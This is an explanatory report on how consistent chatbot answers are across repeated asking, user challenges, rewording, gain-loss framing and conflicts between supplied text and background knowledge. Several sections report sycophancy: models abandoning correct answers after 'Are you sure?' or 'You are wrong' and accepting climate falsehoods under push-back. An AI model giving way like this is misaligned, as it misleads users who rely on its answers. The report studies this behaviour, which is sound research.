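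The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots in these everyday conditions in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed by hand the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. These ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, which Full Fact defined as giving materially the same answer over time and across different ways of asking.

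Many answers were accurate and reliable, and Full Fact found only "a handful of cases" of clear inconsistency. In one, a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

A wrong answer on Sunday and a right one on Monday don't show that the system changed overnight. If a chatbot has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly each day, it has about an even chance of getting it wrong at least once in 70 days (1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.51). A tester would need to ask the question several times a day to detect a change in the system. If the answers vary as much within a day as between days, the variation is probably due to chance. A lasting shift that starts on a particular date probably comes from a new model version or new search results. The new answer may also be correct, because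 the true answer to a question about benefits or voting rules can change within 70 days.

### Asking again in the same conversation

When a user responds to an answer with "Are you sure?", the model receives a new prompt made up of the original question, its first answer and that reply. It can therefore give a different answer even if every step of the computation is repeatable.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,985 multiple-choice questions from MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. After the model's first answer they sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", and repeated the same message nine times without adding any information about the problem. The temperature was zero. The table compares accuracy on the first answer with the lowest accuracy at any later point:

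| Repeated message | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

Choosing the lowest point exaggerates the decline a little, because accuracy fluctuated from turn to turn. But as a control, the researchers repeated 500 of the questions nine times to Gemini 1.5 Flash without expressing doubt, and its accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. Repetition alone therefore can't account for a drop of ten points or more. Individual answers in the control may still have changed, since newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones.

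In a smaller test, each follow-up message also reworded the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 81.2% to 71.5% on MathQA when the message began with "Are you sure?", and from 80.4% to 50.0% when it began with "You are wrong". GPT-4o lost only 5.4 points on a general knowledge test when the message began with "You are wrong".

He and colleagues describe the decline with two probabilities. Let p be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and q the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If accuracy is now a, then at the next turn it is

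a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q

and if the user continues indefinitely, it settles at q/(p + q). For example, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, a model that starts at 80% falls to 76%, then to 73%, and eventually to 67%. The starting accuracy has no effect on where it ends up.

The formula helps to interpret the lowest figure in the table. MathQA questions have five options, so a model that always switches to one of the other four at random when it reads "You are wrong" has p = 1 and q = 0.25, and its accuracy settles at 20%. GPT-4.1-nano fell to 19.1%. It didn't necessarily behave this way on every question, but by that point its answers were no more accurate than guesses.

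The formula also explains why repeated challenges can raise a very low score. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-nano started at around 10% and gained about two points. He and colleagues suggest that random switching may be the cause, since a model that gets nearly everything wrong has few right answers to switch away from.

### Why giving way is different from chance

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with the user. Training is one likely source, because developers adjust chatbots partly based on how people rate the chatbots' answers, and people often like to hear that they are right.

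Chance and sycophancy can both turn a yes into a no, but they need different remedies. Chance moves answers in either direction, and a majority vote over many runs removes much of its effect. With sycophancy, a user's objection pushes the model away from the answer it has just given. If a tester replays the same challenged conversation 100 times, the model may give way nearly every time, and a vote will then return the wrong answer. Neither a temperature of zero nor batch-invariant computation would prevent this. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor test of whether an answer is stable. Asking the question again in a fresh conversation is better, because the second answer doesn't depend on the first one or on the user's doubt.

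A model is sometimes right to change its answer after an objection. A user who says that a lease has a second page the model hasn't seen is giving it relevant information. "You are wrong" contains much less information, and "Are you sure?" contains hardly any.

For their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, published in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Every model abandoned some of these answers, and some even accepted falsehoods, for example that climate change is mainly due to something other than carbon dioxide. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to Das (2026) in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*.

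About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. That is a share of the changed answers, not of all correct answers. If no answers changed back, the first objection accounts for about 25 to 28 points of the 31-to-35-point fall, and everything after it for another six or seven. The early losses are more worrying because simple disagreement gives a model no reason to doubt an established fact, while fabricated evidence is harder to dismiss for a model that can't look anything up.

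Models scored much higher on the same questions when nobody objected. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that models explained established climate facts correctly 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the test. These figures roughly describe what someone who asks and accepts the answer will get, but they don't apply to someone who argues.

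*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona, 2026) reports that some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement in long conversations, which the researchers named "reverberation". The study tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When users kept repeating false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics.

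Marvin Slepian, the senior researcher, warns that someone who relied on such a model might act or not act "based simply on chance". The model's changes of answer need not be random, though they may look that way to the user. Each turn adds text to the prompt, so a model could change its answers in the same way every time someone replayed the conversation.

The Arizona team also found that four of the seven models corrected all their errors when they got a second opportunity, which seems to favour asking again. But a model that drops any answer the user questions will also correct many errors, and on yes-or-no questions it will correct all of them. To tell checking from giving way, testers have to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones. In both cases q will be high, but p will be low in a model that checks its work and high in one that gives way.

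CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds* reports on a test in which TELUS Digital, a company that sells AI services, challenged four models' answers. The challenges did not reliably lead to the right answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its correct answers and corrected some of its mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often kept its answer after "Are you sure?" but tended to change it after "You are wrong".

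## How much does rewording or reframing a question change the answer?

Two people who want to know the same thing rarely type the same words. One tenant asks a chatbot whether his lease lets him sublet, and another asks whether subletting is allowed under the lease. The model computes different probabilities from the two prompts because their wording differs. Sycophancy plays no part, since neither tenant has objected to an answer.

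Rewording questions usually changes a model's average score by a few points at most, but it changes the answers to a larger share of individual questions. Reframing means asking for the same judgement in a different form, such as a price instead of a choice, and it can have a much bigger effect.

### Thirteen models and four sets of questions

Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Four were from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the other nine were open models from Meta and Alibaba with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. The questions came from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (1,129 short factual questions), TruthfulQA (511 questions about common misconceptions), GSM8K (989 school word problems) and MATH-500 (152 harder mathematics problems).

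The researchers varied the paraphrases by giving the model that wrote them a different cue each time. Some cues concerned structure, such as reordering the clauses or turning a question into a statement. Others set a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. After the checks on meaning described earlier, each GSM8K question had 8.4 paraphrases on average. All 13 models answered at a temperature of zero. For the factual questions, four of them also graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three of the four agreed.

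Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But mismatch rates reached 23%, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. Those peaks all come from Qwen-3 models with 4 billion weights or fewer, which are small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-4.1 was steadier:

| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 94.0% | 38.3% |
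| Average accuracy over wordings | 89.7% | 37.4% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 93.6% | 38.4% |
| Mismatch rate | 3.1% | 13.9% |
| Paraphrase sets with conflicting answers | 15.1% | 29.7% |
| Right answers lost in the majority vote | 1.9% | 11.3% |

On SimpleQA, the majority vote was right almost exactly as often as the original answer, although the two differed on one question in seven. For GPT-4.1, the vote lost the right answer on 4.3% of all questions and gained it on 4.4%, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The remaining mismatches, about five percentage points, were switches between a wrong answer and no answer. These don't affect accuracy, but they matter to users, who are better off with "I don't know" than with a confident mistake.

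GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one wording, but only 25.0% in every wording. Faghih and colleagues suggest that different wordings activate different associations in the model, though they didn't test this.

The study reports two figures for the share of GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 got right in every wording, 70.0% and 87.2%. The 87.2% figure doesn't fit the other results. If GPT-4.1 were right on every wording of 87.2% of questions, and on at least half the wordings of the further 6.4% that it got right by majority vote, its average accuracy would be at least 90.4%, which is higher than the reported 89.7%. The share of conflicting sets implies a third figure, about 81%. The mismatch rate is safer to rely on because it agrees with the separately reported flip rates.

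### Faulty paraphrases and chance

Faulty paraphrases probably caused some of the changes on GSM8K. All 13 models scored lower across wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, while their majority-vote scores changed less. A few faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern. If one drops a condition from a word problem, every model gets it wrong, but the answers to the sound paraphrases still decide the majority vote. Human annotators also disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, more than on any other benchmark.

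Another possible cause is that the models had seen the original GSM8K questions in training and partly memorised them. Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the only cause, because models also failed some questions in their original wording and then answered paraphrases of them correctly.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. The rate for Llama-3 8B, a weaker model, fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Their conclusion that the findings hold under stricter checks is true of the weaker models, but the already small effect in the two stronger models shrank by a third to a half.

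Chance explains a little more of the mismatch between wordings. In their later study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues also repeated identical prompts at a temperature of zero. Two runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for two different wordings. A mismatch rate of 2% or 3% could therefore be mostly noise, but GPT-4.1's 13.9% on SimpleQA is well above the range for identical prompts.

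### Larger models and written reasoning

The six Qwen-3 models belong to one family and can answer either directly or after written reasoning, so they allow a fairly clean comparison. These are their mismatch rates:

| Weights (billions) | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with reasoning | SimpleQA, direct | SimpleQA, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17.7% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7 | 11.4% | 7.2% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
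| 4 | 5.7% | 3.8% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 4.8% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

On the word problems, larger models were more consistent, and reasoning helped at every size. On SimpleQA, size helped much less, and reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six models. A likely reason is that a word problem's prompt contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can start differently and still get the same number. A model can't work out a fact it doesn't reliably recall, such as a birth date, and more reasoning gives it more chances to reach a different guess.

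The smallest model's mismatch rate of 9.1% is another example of consistency without accuracy. The model declined to answer 90% of the SimpleQA questions and got none right. With reasoning, it attempted most of them but was nearly always wrong, and its mismatch rate tripled.

TruthfulQA fits this explanation less well, because it also tests knowledge, yet reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at all six model sizes. The comparison is not exact, since the largest model's results cover 388 questions without reasoning and only 275 with it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Faghih and colleagues found in their later study that reasoning reduced the Qwen-3 models' accuracy by 3.0 points on average, but reduced the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points.

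All of these models are older than today's best. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and the leading companies have replaced their models several times since. The figures are therefore better evidence of the kind of instability to expect in a current chatbot than of how much to expect.

### Are the scoring programs to blame?

Concern about wording grew partly from studies of prompt format. Faghih and colleagues cite Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), who found that trivial changes to a prompt's layout could change accuracy by up to 76 points. They also cite *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), in which small changes to math problems, or an added irrelevant clause, caused large differences in performance. *GSM-Symbolic* changed the problems themselves, so it tested more than paraphrasing.

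Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from rigid scoring, which can mark a correct answer wrong because its format has changed. Some scoring programs compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of using its written answer.

To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. They scored the answers by the usual rigid methods, and also had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, on a set of school science questions ranged from 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 90%. When the language model judged the answers, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 points to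 half a point. The ranking of the four open models also changed far less between versions, and the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is a serious objection to studies that report large swings in average scores, but a much weaker one to the Maryland results. Faghih and colleagues already scored factual answers by meaning and treated equivalent numbers as equal, and they too found that averages barely change. Their main finding is about individual questions.

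Hua and colleagues' data also show changes on individual questions. Human raters checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. On 73% of questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. The share was 88% on SimpleQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions on which the small model tested was probably guessing much of the time. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, but even with people doing the scoring, the answers to the other 27% of questions were right under some versions and wrong under others. Only the instructions varied, not the questions, so these figures don't directly measure the effect of paraphrasing a question.

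### Newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tried three kinds of paraphrase on each and took the one that lowered the score most. With that paraphrase, Claude lost only 0.4 points on average, while GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. Typos, wrong spacing and similar errors lowered scores more, by up to 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5.

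Well-written paraphrases may therefore understate the problem for people who type in a hurry. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote their paraphrases, may have made some questions easier by standardising the language. The drops they report are changes in average accuracy, so Claude's 0.4-point drop could conceal many more changed answers.

Moral judgements looked steadier in a small test. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave ten scenarios in two wordings each to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged them with and without written reasoning. Every model gave both wordings the same yes-or-no verdict for nine or ten of the ten scenarios, and the verdicts matched in 94 of 100 comparisons across all models and settings.

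These models are newer than those in the Maryland study, and progress may partly explain the difference, but ten pairs are too few to show it. A model that changed its verdict on 23% of pairs in the long run would have a 29% chance of changing it on at most one pair in a sample of ten. The 100 comparisons don't solve this, because they reuse the same ten scenarios, which Madur wrote and no independent panel validated. Rewording is also unlikely to change the verdict on a scenario with a clear answer.

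In a larger test, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what to protect first, for example when rain starts to fall on both a watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 reworded prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the dog, or its equivalent, first. According to the paper, this doesn't rule out effects from other rewordings. As with accuracy, changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average.

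### The same odds as a gain or a loss

A doctor can say that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation or that 10 of 100 die. The odds are the same, but people often find the first statement more reassuring. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Rewording a question from gains to losses shifts answers in a predictable direction, unlike most paraphrases.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes decisions, each worded in terms of gains and in terms of losses. The models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their recommendations differed between the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4%), far more often than between repeated runs of the same wording. The recommendation went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording in 1,301 cases, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681.

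Only 1.9% of the changes, or about 0.6% of all cases, were reversals between yes and no. The rest involved "uncertain", so framing often affected whether the model gave a definite answer but seldom reversed it. All seven models also rated the risk higher on average when the odds were presented as losses. The wording of the odds seems to be the main cause of the changes, because putting the probabilities into one standard form cut the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7% in a matched comparison.

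Access to more information did not reliably remove the framing effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that could open cards with further details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The researchers measured the gap between how often a model chose the safe option under one wording and under the other. In a balanced comparison of 18 combinations of a model and a limit on cards, the gap was reliably below ten percentage points in two, ten still showed an effect, and six were inconclusive. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points.

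The same paper tested students. Their decisions differed by 19 points between the wordings when they had opened no cards or one card, but showed no clear difference when they had opened more. The students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been more careful anyway, so this doesn't prove that seeing more cards makes people less sensitive to wording. The six models all answered without written reasoning. The paper cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models are largely insensitive to whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss.

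### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Reasoning has not removed another framing problem. In an invented example, one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and another offers a 25% chance of $32. Both are worth $8 on average, so either choice is reasonable. But someone who chooses the safer gamble shouldn't then put a higher price on the riskier one.

People often reverse their preferences when a question is reframed, which researchers call a preference reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the idea to experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), which Grether and Plott (1979) later made popular in economics.

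A preregistered experiment looked for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a likely small payoff and an unlikely large one. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two gambles in a pair, named a selling price for the safer one, and named a selling price for the riskier one. Each model did each task ten times, at both its lowest and its highest reasoning setting.

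Choosing and pricing are different questions, so the answers can't simply match. They should, however, imply the same ranking. Let c be the share of runs in which the model chooses the safer gamble, and v the chance that it prices the safer gamble higher, with ties counted as half. If we pair the choices and prices at random, the inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term covers choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher, and the second covers the opposite. For example, if a model chooses the safer gamble in 90% of runs but prices it higher in only 40%, the rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%.

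A high inconsistency rate alone doesn't prove that the model has conflicting preferences, because a model that tossed a coin for every answer would have c = v = 0.5 and an inconsistency rate of 50%. The experiment used two checks to separate systematic inconsistency from noise. First, coin tosses would produce both kinds of reversal equally often, so a clear majority in one direction suggests a systematic cause. Second, the difference between c and v is the minimum possible inconsistency rate, however the choices and prices are paired. This minimum is zero for the coin-tossing model and 50% in the example above.

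| Average over four models | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum possible inconsistency | 34.2% | 27.1% |

At the lowest reasoning settings, total inconsistency was close to what coin tosses would give, but the answers were far from random. About four in five reversals went in the direction seen in people, and most of the inconsistency was unavoidable. Higher reasoning settings lowered the total for every model, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5. They mainly removed noise, as the part of the total above the minimum fell from 14.2 points to 3.6, while the minimum fell by only 7.1 points. Asking a reasoning model several times and taking the majority answer would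 therefore leave most of the inconsistency.

The models were not simply bad at comparing gambles. On eight control pairs, in which one gamble was plainly better, they were rarely inconsistent.

One possible explanation, borrowed from research on people, is that asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, while asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Models may also have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversals. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a firm that asks a model which sales leads to call, and separately asks it what each lead is worth, may get two conflicting rankings.

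### People trip over the same details

Preference reversals are one sign that models share some inconsistencies with people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for other signs in everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 models short stories, each with a missing word and two options for filling it in.

Some of the stories differ in a single word that should reverse the answer. When Ali turns on the stove, soup on the stove gets warmer, but soup on the table gets colder. People and models did well on the stove story and poorly on the table story. In other pairs, the changed word should make no difference. When Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people saw that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% saw this for stew on the table.

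The direction of the question also affected accuracy. People and models easily worked out where Ali must be standing if he pushes on a wagon and it moves. But when the story placed Ali in the wagon and asked what happens when he pushes on it, they usually got it wrong. Both questions depend on the fact that you can't push a wagon along from inside it.

When people in a second group got questions wrong, Studdiford and Lupyan showed them those questions again later in the session. People tended to repeat their mistakes and even defend them, so careless clicking doesn't explain the human errors. Some of these answers may not be mistakes in the ordinary sense, though. A reader may reasonably assume that a story mentions the stove because it heats the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their questions are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only for the more likely of two words.

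They conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on matching patterns in the whole content of a problem, rather than on an abstract model of how the world works. If so, a language model's sensitivity to irrelevant details doesn't show that it can't reason, because people would fail the same test.

The strongest models were more accurate than people, with GPT-5.2 averaging 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, compared with 71% for people. These models also resembled people less, because they avoided many of the mistakes people make. A user therefore can't count on a strong model to make mistakes only where a person would.

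## When does a model follow the text it is given, and when its background knowledge?

The text in a prompt may disagree with what a model learned in training. For example, a hospital's protocol may set a different dose from the textbook, or a news report may describe an election held after training ended. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and a model does not always follow the same source when one occurs.

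### The standard experiment

To test whether a model follows a text or its background knowledge, researchers first ask it a question without any text and record its answer. They then give it a passage that supports a different answer and ask the question again.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made such passages by swapping names. They took a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They summarise such results as a memorisation ratio:

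memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + new answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 20% of questions, the new one to 48% and a third answer to the remaining 32%, its ratio is 20/(20 + 48), or 29%. Third answers were common. One altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

Most of the experiments used T5, an early Google model that the researchers trained to answer questions from passages. T5 gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions, and up to 75% after training on another. It did so 29.5% of the time on questions it had trained on, but only 1.5% of the time on new questions whose answers had never appeared in that training. T5 also relied more on memory if the passages it trained with had often lacked the answer, presumably because it had learned that passages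 weren't very useful.

### Why two studies seemed to disagree

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes an apparent contradiction in this research. According to its summary, Longpre and colleagues found that models kept to their background knowledge 47% of the time, while a later study found that models followed the text 96% of the time. The first figure implies that models followed the text roughly 53% of the time, compared with 96% in the later study.

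*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the later study. The researchers asked each model for an answer and a short background passage supporting it. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. A program checked that each passage supported its answer, and the researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own passage. When both passages in the prompt contradicted a model's original answer, ChatGPT followed them in 96% of the cases where it gave one of the two answers, GPT-4 in 91%, and Google's PaLM2 in 84%.

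The usual explanation is that swapping names leaves clues to the original answer. If a passage calls London the capital of the USA and mentions its Washington Monument, the monument is still a clue that the answer is Washington. Xie and colleagues tested this by giving the same models passages with swapped names and fluent passages. The models often kept their original answers when names were swapped, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2, but mostly followed the fluent passages. Since only the passages differed, this is good evidence for the explanation.

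Jeripity Venkata accepts the explanation but did not test it directly, because his experiments used only one kind of text, a single false sentence such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Four of his five models still followed that sentence 96% to 99% of the time. Text therefore does not have to be long and persuasive for a model to follow it, at least when nothing else in the text points to the original answer.

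Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights, comparing a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The passage made all 31 models follow the text more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

The passages probably don't explain the whole difference between 47% and 96%, because the models also differed. T5's ratio changed greatly (29.5% versus 1.5%) depending on whether it had trained on the same answers. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no such training on the test's passages.

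### Different tasks need different sources

In both studies, the right answer was the one in the passage. But someone who asks a model to check a suspicious leaflet wants it to use its background knowledge, and someone who asks for a literature review wants it to use both that knowledge and the text it is given. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the facts the same and varied the task.

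They started with questions that have more than one defensible answer. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the other. This removed about 79% of the questions for Mistral-7B and 99% for OLMo2-7B, two small open models, so the OLMo2-7B results rest on only 177 questions. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, 7,250 questions remained.

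Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. A plausible contradiction fits common sense and could be true. For example, if the model's answer is that boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that the pull of Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party of tiny aliens did.

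There were five tasks. In one question, the model's own answer is that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, while the passage lists jobs in IT, medicine, engineering and trading:

| Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | The passage's sentence about IT and other jobs |
| Answer only from the passage | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
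| Answer only from background knowledge | Fishing |
| Combine the passage with background knowledge | Both |
| Answer from two passages that disagree | Both |

Except in the copying task, the model explained its reasoning and then chose from four options.

Conflict between the passage and a model's background knowledge made little difference to copying. But background knowledge did affect GPT-5.2's answers when it was clearly told to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with what the model already knew. This was the largest gap among the six models, so a newer and stronger model did not reduce the problem.

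Sun and colleagues report that all six models did worse on this task when the passage contradicted their background knowledge. But in their detailed results, Mistral-7B did better on those passages when the instruction was worded neutrally. It scored 58% when the passage contradicted its background knowledge and 45% when the passage agreed with it.

As a further check, they looked only at questions that three of the models had answered correctly with an agreeing passage, and found lower accuracy with contradicting passages. This adds little, because the selection guarantees 100% accuracy with agreeing passages, so accuracy with contradicting ones could only be equal or lower.

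The reverse task gave the most striking result. GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge:

| Passage | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agrees with its background knowledge | 89.2% |
| Contradicts it implausibly | 71.8% |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 33.7% |

An accuracy of 33.7% is not far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. But some of the GPT-5.2 answers marked wrong may have followed the instruction, which was to answer from the model's "own belief". The plausible passages contained real text with defensible answers, and a person who changed their mind after reading good evidence would also fail this test, because it accepts only the answer given before reading. This objection doesn't apply to the implausible passages, which still lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 17 points.

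### Explanations and repetition

Sun and colleagues also added an explanation to the plausible passages of why the passage's answer was right. With a neutral instruction, this had opposite effects on Mistral-7B's accuracy in two tasks:

| Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passage | 57.5% | 71.5% |
| Answer only from background knowledge | 15.3% | 7.6% |

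The explanation made the model rely more on the passage in both tasks, although only one task called for this. Adding a justification to a document may therefore help a model summarise it more faithfully but make the model worse at spotting its errors.

As a control for length, the researchers repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition also improved answers that had to come only from the passage. Its effect on answers that depend on background knowledge is less clear, because the paper's abstract warns of harm but its main text reports little interference.

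Repetition did cause trouble when the model had to report both answers from two conflicting passages. When the contradicting passage was repeated, the share of errors in which models gave only that passage's answer rose from 23% to 48%. A search that returns five copies of one press release could have a similar effect.

A stronger instruction did not reliably help. Telling the models that they "MUST strictly and exclusively" use the right source raised Mistral-7B's average score across tasks from 46.5% to 49.5% but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5% to 30.8%.

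Knowledge conflicts can also affect scoring when a model judges the answers, as in several of the rewording studies. In a check of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement). In one case, a passage falsely recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked an answer wrong for repeating this advice. Its task was only to check whether the answer matched the reference answer, "Yes" (a toothache can be treated at home).

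### The instruction alone

In *Three Regimes*, Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on 100 simple factual questions. Each prompt contained the same false sentence, and only the instruction changed. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five models followed the sentence essentially every time. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence on 6% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 12%, Llama 4 Maverick on 51% and DeepSeek V3 on 71%.

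GPT-5.5's 6% is far below GPT-5.2's failure rate of two thirds on the questions with plausible passages. GPT-5.5 is newer, but the tests also differed in ways that made his easier. His false sentence gave no evidence for its claim, while many of the passages in *Task Matters* were real text about a disputed question. His instruction also warned of errors, whereas the one in *Task Matters* was to ignore the passage, with no mention of errors. The difference in results between his two instructions may therefore be partly due to the warning, and not only to which source the model was told to use.

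The type of task had the strongest effect of the factors Jeripity Venkata varied. But he used only assertions without supporting evidence, so he could not compare the effect of instructions with that of better evidence. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that good evidence can outweigh an instruction to ignore it.

### Familiar and invented names

Background knowledge can also help a model read a document. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) measured this by changing the names in a text but keeping the reasoning the same.

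The researchers used the introductions of 100 Wikipedia-based articles on subjects such as famous people, companies and space missions, with 12 questions for each. For every article they made ten invented versions with new names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. If a text listed 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up, and events had to stay in the same order. In one version, a country called Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938 and forms a council in 1949, so the correct answer to a question about the years between the two events is 11. A model that can subtract the dates in the real article should also be able to subtract these.

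The prompt told nine models to use only the document. All nine scored lower on the invented versions:

| Model | Real names and facts | Invented | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | × 1.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | × 1.53 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | × 1.36 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | × 1.06 |

For Claude, a drop of 3.4 points meant 78% more mistakes. The nine models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the substitutions. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 15.7 points, comes from one small model, OLMo-3 7B Instruct, on one type of question.

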